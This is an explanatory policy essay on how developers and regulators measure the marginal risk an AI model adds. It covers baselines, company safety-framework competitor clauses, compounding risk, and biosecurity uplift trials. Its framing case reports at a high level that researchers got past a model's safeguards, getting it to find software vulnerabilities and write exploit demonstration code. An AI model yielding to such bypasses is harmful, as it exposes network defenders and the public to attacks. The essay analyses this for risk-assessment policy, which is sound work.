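# Resolving disputes between AI developers and regulators over a model's marginal risk

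## What does it mean to say that a model adds risk?

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a new AI model, after learning that researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The developer, Anthropic, took the model offline for 18 days. Anthropic objected in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results.

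Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk there would be without it. Absolute risk is the total risk once the model is available, whatever its source. If criminals already have good tools for breaking into hospital networks, one more tool may add little risk, even though the hospitals are in serious danger. A developer who says its model changes almost nothing and an official who says the danger is intolerable can then both be right.

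Marginal risk is undefined until someone chooses a baseline to represent the situation without the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research group GovAI, lists several candidates: how well humans do the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

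### The arithmetic

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe how safety-critical industries usually express risk: the severity of a harm times its likelihood. With several kinds of harm the products add up, so that

marginal risk = Σᵢ (Pᵢ(model) − Pᵢ(baseline)) × Sᵢ

Here i runs over the kinds of harm, Pᵢ is the probability of each over a fixed period such as a year, and Sᵢ is its severity, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Absolute risk is the same sum without the subtraction. Some terms can be negative, since a model that helps defenders find and patch holes in their software makes certain break-ins less likely. The formula holds severity fixed, so if a model makes attacks bigger as well as more frequent, small and large attacks have to count as separate kinds of harm.

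A developer and a regulator can describe the same model's risk with different figures, each quoting the one that suits it. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% at the baseline and 1.5% with the model. The developer can report that the model adds half a percentage point, and the regulator can report that it raises the risk by 50%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 10 to 15 a year, so the marginal risk is 5 deaths a year and the absolute risk is 15. The choice of period also changes the figures. Over ten years, if the yearly chances stay constant, the probability of at least one attack rises from about 9.6% to about 14%.

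Williams and colleagues say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, while a comparison can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. In the example, this is much truer of the ratio than of the difference. An experiment might show that people succeed at a task 50% more often with the model. But converting that 50% into half a percentage point requires the 1% baseline, which is the kind of rare-event estimate that the comparison was meant to avoid.

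### Uplift, thresholds and safeguards

Uplift is how much better, faster or more often a person completes a harmful task with the model than with baseline tools. It is one component of marginal risk. A model could double the number of novices who complete a difficult laboratory procedure and still add almost no risk, if nobody who wants to cause harm attempts it or if they all fail at a later step.

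A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a law or a company's policy requires a restriction or safeguard. AI companies mostly set theirs by capability, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a proxy for risk because it captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out context, such as who the attackers are. Many of these thresholds include a comparison. In Meta's 2025 framework, Williams and colleagues report, the "critical" level applies only to a model without which the threat scenario would not occur. Amazon's test is whether a model gives material uplift beyond other publicly available research or existing tools. Under such wording, a dispute about the baseline is also a dispute about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

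Safeguards are measures to keep a model from helping people cause harm. Some are built in by training the model to decline dangerous requests. Others are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that turn dangerous. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get the model to do what the safeguards are meant to block.

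*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could account for safeguards when calculating marginal risk. The developer first estimates the existing risk from how long a novice would need to cause the harm without the AI assistant and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with an unprotected assistant. Next, it tests the safeguards to measure how much time and effort they add for an attacker, and uses the results to estimate the risk with safeguards in place. Subtracting the existing risk from this last estimate gives the marginal risk. The paper calls this calculation an "uplift model", and people often use "uplift" to mean the whole of the added risk.

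### How the idea entered AI policy

Engineers and regulators compared new risks with old ones long before AI. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The idea took hold in AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and nobody can recall them. Some researchers warned that such models would help people make bioweapons or run scams, while others pointed to gains for competition and science.

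In a policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), researchers who thought the debate lacked precision asked practitioners to consider marginal risk relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. Several of them then developed the idea into a method. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked what additional risk society faces because of open-weight models, compared with older technologies, closed models "or other relevant reference points". According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the paper came out a week after the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public more than 50 questions on the same subject, for a report that would inform federal policy.

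The method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. Then the analyst presents evidence of the risk that the models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from spear-phishing to biosecurity, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They thought this explained much of the disagreement. For example, one researcher observes that an open-weight model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and another that the same information is on the internet. Without a stated comparison, they reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is dangerous.

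The 2024 paper found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the result far more easily than Photoshop. It rated the marginal risk as low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since security tools had done this for years, and reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open-weight models. This second finding assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic described Mythos 5, a version of the Fable 5 model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 is a closed model, so this does not refute the 2024 finding, but it casts doubt on the assumption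 and suggests that a finding of low marginal risk can become outdated.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* applied the idea beyond open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked three scholars in September 2024 for advice on governing generative AI, and Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the 2024 paper, was one of the report's lead writers. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk", and ask whether AI models present risks beyond those that society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. Meanwhile, companies were using the same term for a different comparison. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted at least six whose safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

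### Five points of disagreement

Bommasani and colleagues trace expert disagreement over the less settled risks, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, to differing views of what models can do and how those capabilities lead to danger. Disputes between developers and governments have at least three more sources: the baseline, the credit due to safeguards, and the amount of risk that is acceptable. Better testing can narrow some of these differences, but it can't settle which baseline to use or how much risk a society should accept.

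1. The baseline. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced with the output of models already in use, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. That is a post-AI baseline, which includes the AI models already available, where a pre-AI baseline would stop at search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. The choice can swamp everything else. If the 1% in the worked example already includes the contribution of rival models, and the chance without any modern AI would be 0.2%, the new model brings the total to half a point above one baseline and 1.3 points above the other.

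2. What the evidence shows. The researchers, who worked at Amazon, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic saw routine defensive work in this. An official could read the same report as proof that the safeguards give way, and wonder what a more determined user would get. Officials had in fact grown more worried, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), since Anthropic's own warning earlier in the year that Mythos was adept at finding flaws that hackers could weaponise. Missing evidence divides people too. Kapoor and colleagues were careful to say that the six incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong; on their own, they did not demonstrate an increase in risk. "Not demonstrated" can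 mean "small" to a developer and "unknown" to a regulator.

3. How test results carry over to real harm. A test measures answers to questions or success at a set task, and a real attack needs much else. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information might not be a major barrier in the first place. Somebody has to judge how far a score moves the probabilities in the formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) brings that judgement into the open: experts estimate how a given benchmark result would change factors such as the chance that each tactic in an attack succeeds, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range for the overall risk. Such models need an assumption about attackers as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers scenarios from phishing to state espionage, counts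 as marginal risk whatever appears when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Anyone who expects criminals to adopt AI slowly will arrive at a lower figure from the same test scores.

4. How far safeguards count. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Fable 5 has much the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) maintains that these bring its risk down to about that of models already on the market. If so, Fable 5 adds little. If the safeguards fail completely, it is Mythos 5 in the hands of the public. The same statement concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, and that a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of abilities, will probably turn up eventually. A party that gives the safeguards full credit and a party that plans for their failure are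 in effect assessing two different models. With open-weight models there is less to argue about, since users can retrain the model until the safeguards are gone.

5. How much risk is acceptable. Two parties could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about whether half a percentage point is too much. Older industries have fixed figures for this, which Ziosi and colleagues quote. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. These are limits on absolute risk, and in aviation a public regulator sets them. For AI the nearest equivalents are mostly the capability thresholds that companies have written for themselves. Benefits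 come in here as well: Kapoor and colleagues say plainly that their method cannot decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the gains against the added risk. When Anthropic protested that a narrow potential bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry, it was arguing about acceptable risk. That argument could stand even if Fable 5 had added some.

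## Which baseline should a model be compared with?

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models already in use, but it could have chosen from at least four other baselines. The choice can determine whether a model looks harmless or alarming. Two years before that dispute, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that for many AI risks it was unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own systems or only its competitors'.

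### Five candidates

Suppose again that the yearly chance of some attack is 0.2% without modern AI, 1% with the models already available, and 1.5% once a new model is out.

A pre-AI baseline starts from the 0.2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes this approach. It uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate each factor in a scenario for attackers who have no language models, then estimates how language models change the result. Because the baseline doesn't change, figures for models released years apart remain comparable. But the comparison counts everything earlier models already made possible as part of each new model's marginal risk. And, as the paper notes, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no pre-AI version to compare with.

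A developer can also choose a later date for a fixed baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes modern AI, since GPT-4 was among those models, but it stays fixed as newer models are released.

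A post-AI baseline starts from the 1% and changes with every release. It measures what would change today if the new model disappeared. Comparing the model with one named rival is a narrower version, and it requires facts about the rival's safeguards that the rival may keep secret.

The developer's own previous model is a much easier baseline to test, because the developer has full access to both models. The UK AI Security Institute used this baseline in November 2024 for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, this baseline favours a company whose last model was already dangerous.

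Finally, a developer can compare releasing its model with holding it back, which requires forecasting what rivals would do. If they would release an equivalent in six months anyway, the chance of an attack without this release averages 1.25% over the year, and the release adds only 0.25 points. If they would slow down too, it adds the full 0.5 points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses a similar comparison to defend the company's existence. He argues that a careful developer can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if that developer didn't exist, partly by setting an example that rivals feel pressure to match. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. His claim is very hard to test because nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded.

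In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. How much risk this avoids depends on what other developers release in the meantime. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company includes the models it expects from competitors in its baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

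### What developers have written down

Companies choose most of these baselines in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed such policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that six of them made comparisons with competitors. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons for doing so, and none of the six explained how it would assess a rival's model. The GovAI researchers concluded that nobody should accept the practice as standard without much more analysis and public discussion.

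OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, when it revised the 2023 version. Before lowering its requirements, the company must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system has dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the total risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* shortened this to "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to cover new legal requirements, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of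 its approach.

Anthropic has rewritten its clause twice. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 revision set a much lower bar, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept it. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

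Version 3.0 replaced that arrangement in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

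Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, lets the company justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A regulator might dispute "unavoidably", since a government may be able to restrict the other systems too. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

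Other clauses in the same policy use comparisons with competitors to require stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them. Neither promise applies when one capable rival lacks strong safeguards, the situation the older clause addressed. In that case Anthropic falls back on its own plans. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the whole policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

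In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It narrowed its clause in September 2025 by deleting that sentence. Williams and colleagues found that the September version still allows weaker protection against theft for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security.

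Amazon's framework gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, which does not make clear whether a rival's chatbot counts. Microsoft is clearer, because it considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate. If a careless developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, Microsoft's next model adds less risk by comparison.

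### Five releases and two rivals

Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises risk by no more than 10% over the level at the time, and five releases in a row use the full allowance. From a starting level of 100, the risk goes to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 and 161.1:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 10%, even though the total has risen by 61% after five releases. Against a baseline fixed at the start, the second release would already show a rise of 21%. The increases also get larger, with the fifth release adding 14.6 where the first added 10. This is one reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises.

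The five releases could all happen in the same month if five companies each made one. A single company could also split one large advance into five small releases and reach the same level of risk just as quickly. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit the total increase in risk over a period as well as the increase per release.

The ICML paper warns of this outcome, in which every model looks safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised a similar concern about "risk creep". The arithmetic shows that this can happen but not how far it has gone, and Williams and colleagues don't estimate how much total risk has risen.

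Two equivalent models can defeat a marginal comparison without any gradual growth. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that would help the same attackers in the same way, and that an attacker needs only one of them. Risk here could be expected deaths a year:

| Models available | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

Suppose the risk is 2 with neither A's model nor B's available, and 10 with either or both. Compared with a world that already has the other model, each adds 10 − 10 = 0. Both developers can therefore truthfully report no added risk, even though the two models together add 8. Compared with a world that has neither, each model adds 8, for a total of 16, which is twice the real increase.

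Game theory has a standard method for dividing a joint result, the Shapley value. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could arrive. If A comes first it adds 8, and if it comes second it adds 0, so

A's share = ½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 4

B's share is also 4, and the two add up to 8. This method assigns responsibility but does not predict what a restriction would achieve, since withdrawing A's model alone would still save nobody. The shares can also still look small. With eight equivalent models, each developer's share would be 1.

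Meta's "critical" level, reserved for a model without which the catastrophe would not occur, has the same problem. With the numbers in the table, neither A's model nor B's would qualify, although together the two developers have raised the risk fivefold.

The table assumes that the models are perfect substitutes, which is roughly plausible for an attacker who wants one piece of advice and can get it from either. Other risks add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second model almost doubles the risk. Models can also complement each other. Williams and colleagues cite research on how people can misuse combinations of individually safe models. In the extreme case, each model alone would leave the risk at 2, but the two together would raise it to 10. The second release would then add the full 8,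 even if tests of that model alone found nothing wrong.

### If the capability is already public

The case for a moving baseline is that restrictions do harm and should bring some benefit in return. When a government takes a model offline, legitimate users lose access, including people who defend computer networks. If attackers can get equivalent help from another model the same day, those users have lost access without any gain in security.

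*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and apply lighter measures to those well below them. A pre-AI baseline is little help in sorting models this way, because by 2026 even a fairly weak new model may offer far more than a search engine and a textbook. A rule that used only this baseline could restrict models much less capable than those people already have.

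"Already public" is hard to establish. A developer has to show that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers struggle to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. The rival may not disclose all its safeguards, and a developer under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate them.

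Williams and colleagues add that the total stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. These are judgements rather than measurements. A skilled criminal group probably meets the first two conditions, but an amateur may just use the best-known chatbot. The argument fails more plainly for accidents such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, because a second model with weak safeguards exposes more people.

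Capabilities that are publicly available can also stop being available. A developer can quickly withdraw a closed model, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 was valid only while OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 available. An open-weight developer who justified a release by the same comparison would make a removable danger permanent. The paper therefore rejects the idea that a company can justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its previous one, and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially.

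If every company may match the weakest safeguards among its competitors, a single defector can lower safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI can still weaken its safeguards as its rival's weaken. A moving baseline can also reward early release. Once a capability is released, it counts as part of the background for every company, including the one that released it, so a developer that releases a dangerous model before the authorities react has an easier case for releasing the next one.

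Anthropic answers that stopping alone also harms safety, because responsible developers who stop while others continue lose the ability to do safety research and to influence the rest of the industry. Williams and colleagues had observed in 2025 that no framework mentioned competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards; Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to doing so. Anthropic's argument has some force for a company deciding alone, but much less for a government that can restrict several developers at once and so bring about the outcome in the row of the table where neither model is available.

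Critics also object that people don't normally accept "others are doing it too" as an excuse for endangering lives. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable, even though precautions at any single mine would not have prevented the cancer.

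The more risk other developers' models already pose, the easier it is for a developer to argue that its own model adds little. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 50% chance of causing the same irreversible catastrophe. The first developer adds 50 percentage points of risk, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The tenth adds only about 0.1, because catastrophe is already almost certain. Judged by marginal risk, the tenth developer would seem nearly blameless, even though this is when all ten most need to stop. In practice, developers use similar methods, so their chances of failure are probably correlated, which would make the later contributions even smaller. Competition could have the opposite effect by making each company less careful.

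Amodei's defence avoids part of this objection because he claims that Anthropic reduces risk overall by changing how others behave, not that it adds only a little. This is a respectable argument if true, but it needs different evidence, such as evidence that rivals adopted safeguards because Anthropic had them. A test showing that a rival's model can do the same things would not support it.

### A transport rule: at least as safe as before

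European transport regulation has used a moving baseline without the gradual erosion that worries critics of AI frameworks. Under the GAMAB principle (French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Because the comparison is overall, a new railway could be slightly worse in one respect if it made up for that in others.

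Ziosi and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both mention GAMAB as an approach similar to judging AI models against those already on the market, but GAMAB is stricter in two ways. It allows no increase in risk, requiring R(new) ≤ R(old), whereas the regulator in the earlier example accepted R(new) ≤ 1.1 × R(old), which allows the rise of 61% over five releases. GAMAB also takes the state of the art as its reference, while a competitor clause takes a rival with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

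The rule is workable in transport for two reasons. First, a new signalling system usually replaces an old one and does the same job, so requiring it to be at least as safe keeps the total risk from rising if traffic stays the same. A new AI model usually joins those already in use, and often does things they could not. If adding a model that is equally safe per conversation doubles the number of conversations, it will also double the number of accidents. Second, transport authorities have years of accident records for the existing system and have accepted its level of risk, neither of which is generally true of a competitor's AI model that came out a few months ago.

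The rule carries over best when a developer replaces a model with its successor. A regulator could then require the company to strengthen safeguards as capabilities grow, so that the risk with safeguards in place never exceeds the old level. Anthropic's claim that safeguards brought Fable 5 down to about the risk of models already on the market has the same form, although Fable 5 was added to those models rather than replacing one. Whether a model passes such a test depends on how much its safeguards are judged to reduce risk, and GAMAB provides no method for judging that.

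### Keeping a fixed baseline as well

The moving baseline is the right one for a regulator deciding whether to withdraw one model, because it shows what the withdrawal would change, but deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires a fixed baseline. The ICML paper recommends that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. It doesn't ask them to give up either baseline.

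Anthropic's current policy partly does this. For each threat, its risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and they must acknowledge significant absolute risk even where the company's marginal contribution is limited. Tse and colleagues, who favour comparing open models with existing ones, accept that small increases in risk compound over successive releases. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

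A regulator could combine the two baselines by requiring that no release add more than 10% to the current level and that the total never exceed the starting level by more than 50%. Four releases that each added 10% would pass, taking the total to 46.4% above the starting level, but a fifth would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that it had asked for the same percentage as everyone else, and companies that foresaw the limit would hurry to be among the first four. To avoid that, the regulator would need the power to reopen earlier approvals and redistribute the allowance, which it could not do for any model already released with open weights.

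## How is added risk measured, and what can the results show?

Nobody can directly measure how much a model changes the risk from the baseline the parties have chosen, because that would mean counting attacks in two worlds, one with the model and one without. Researchers instead give people a task with and without AI, give the same task to several models, or estimate each step of an attack and multiply the estimates.

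### Uplift trials

An uplift trial is designed like a clinical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to a group that gets AI or a control group that doesn't. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders assess the results without knowing which group each came from. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

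*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory up to that time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They used harmless materials for five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which items on an inventory list they needed.

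The 76 people in the control group provided a pre-AI baseline. They could use the internet, including YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools, even the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Because they could switch freely between the three companies' models, the result concerns mid-2025 AI in general, not the marginal risk of any one model.

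The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, slightly in favour of the control group. The p-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. Hong and colleagues therefore reported no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

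A developer and a regulator can both read the result correctly and still disagree. The developer can point out that novices who had the best models of the day, with safeguards off, did no better than novices with a search engine, and the regulator can point out that the data are compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, the upper end of the interval.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and had recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. The control group's success rate was much lower than expected, and the researchers calculate that at that rate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

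Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight, though a regulator may prefer the 85.5% figure to the p-value.

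Tests at a computer produce much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The two studies are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Because measured uplift depends so much on the task, anyone who wants a large or small figure can get it by choosing which task to test.

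*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, measured how much a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It divided 527 participants into three groups. One group planned with only a search engine, one used the model from the start, and one planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores for likely success are expert opinions.

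The Amazon study also defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. An improvement of 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 would not count, even if it were statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques from their trial, so their result is weak evidence of how much a model would help skilled attackers. An expert might gain less from a model because they already know most of what it can offer, or more because they can tell when it is wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published lessons from one of the trial's authors, who expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder. It is hard to recruit experts and to define success at something new.

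The trial was also short compared with a real weapons project. Each participant had at most 156 hours, did the tasks separately, and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Someone with a year to spend might get past the obstacles that stopped most participants, with or without AI.

Large trials are also slow relative to AI development. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR's author suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests done for each model. This suits closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not releases that can't be reversed.

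*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the same model version throughout a study. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they appeared, including GPT-5 on day 28. This kept the available models closer to what an attacker would have had, but it means the result describes a mixture of models. The guidelines also warn that people in the control group may use AI anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to doing so occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

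### Showing that an effect is small

Medical researchers' standard way to deal with results like these is the non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. That is often good enough, because the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Researchers decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, which they call the margin. They then have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

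Suppose the existing drug cures 85% of patients, and doctors would accept a new one with a cure rate up to 5 percentage points lower. In a trial with 100 patients per group, 85 recover on the old drug and 84 on the new one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 points worse to 9 points better. In a second trial with 1,000 per group, 850 and 840 recover, and the interval runs from 4.2 points worse to 2.2 points better. Neither trial finds a significant difference, but only the second shows that the new drug is acceptable, because the first doesn't rule out a cure rate 11 points lower.

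For AI, the concern is instead that people with the model succeed more often. To show that uplift is small, a developer has to get the upper end of the interval below the margin. Hong and colleagues set no margin because they designed their trial to detect an improvement. The upper end of their interval was 2.62, so the result would have failed with a margin set at a doubling of the success rate but passed with one set at a tripling. Either side could now choose the margin that suits it. To prevent this, medical researchers have to set their margin before they see the data.

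The three rows below show how the choice of rule changes the conclusion. All use a 10-point margin on a 100-point scale, and the Amazon rule is simplified to a single comparison.

| Measured uplift | 95% interval | Rule of Gupta and colleagues | Non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11 to 19 | Material | Above the margin |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Not material | Below the margin |
| 12 points | −3 to 27 | Not material | Inconclusive |

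In the last row, the best estimate exceeds the margin, but the study is too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Under Amazon's rule, a model could avoid a finding of material uplift because too few people took part. Under a non-inferiority rule, a small study wouldn't help the developer in this way, because it couldn't show that the model is safe. The consequence of an inconclusive result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

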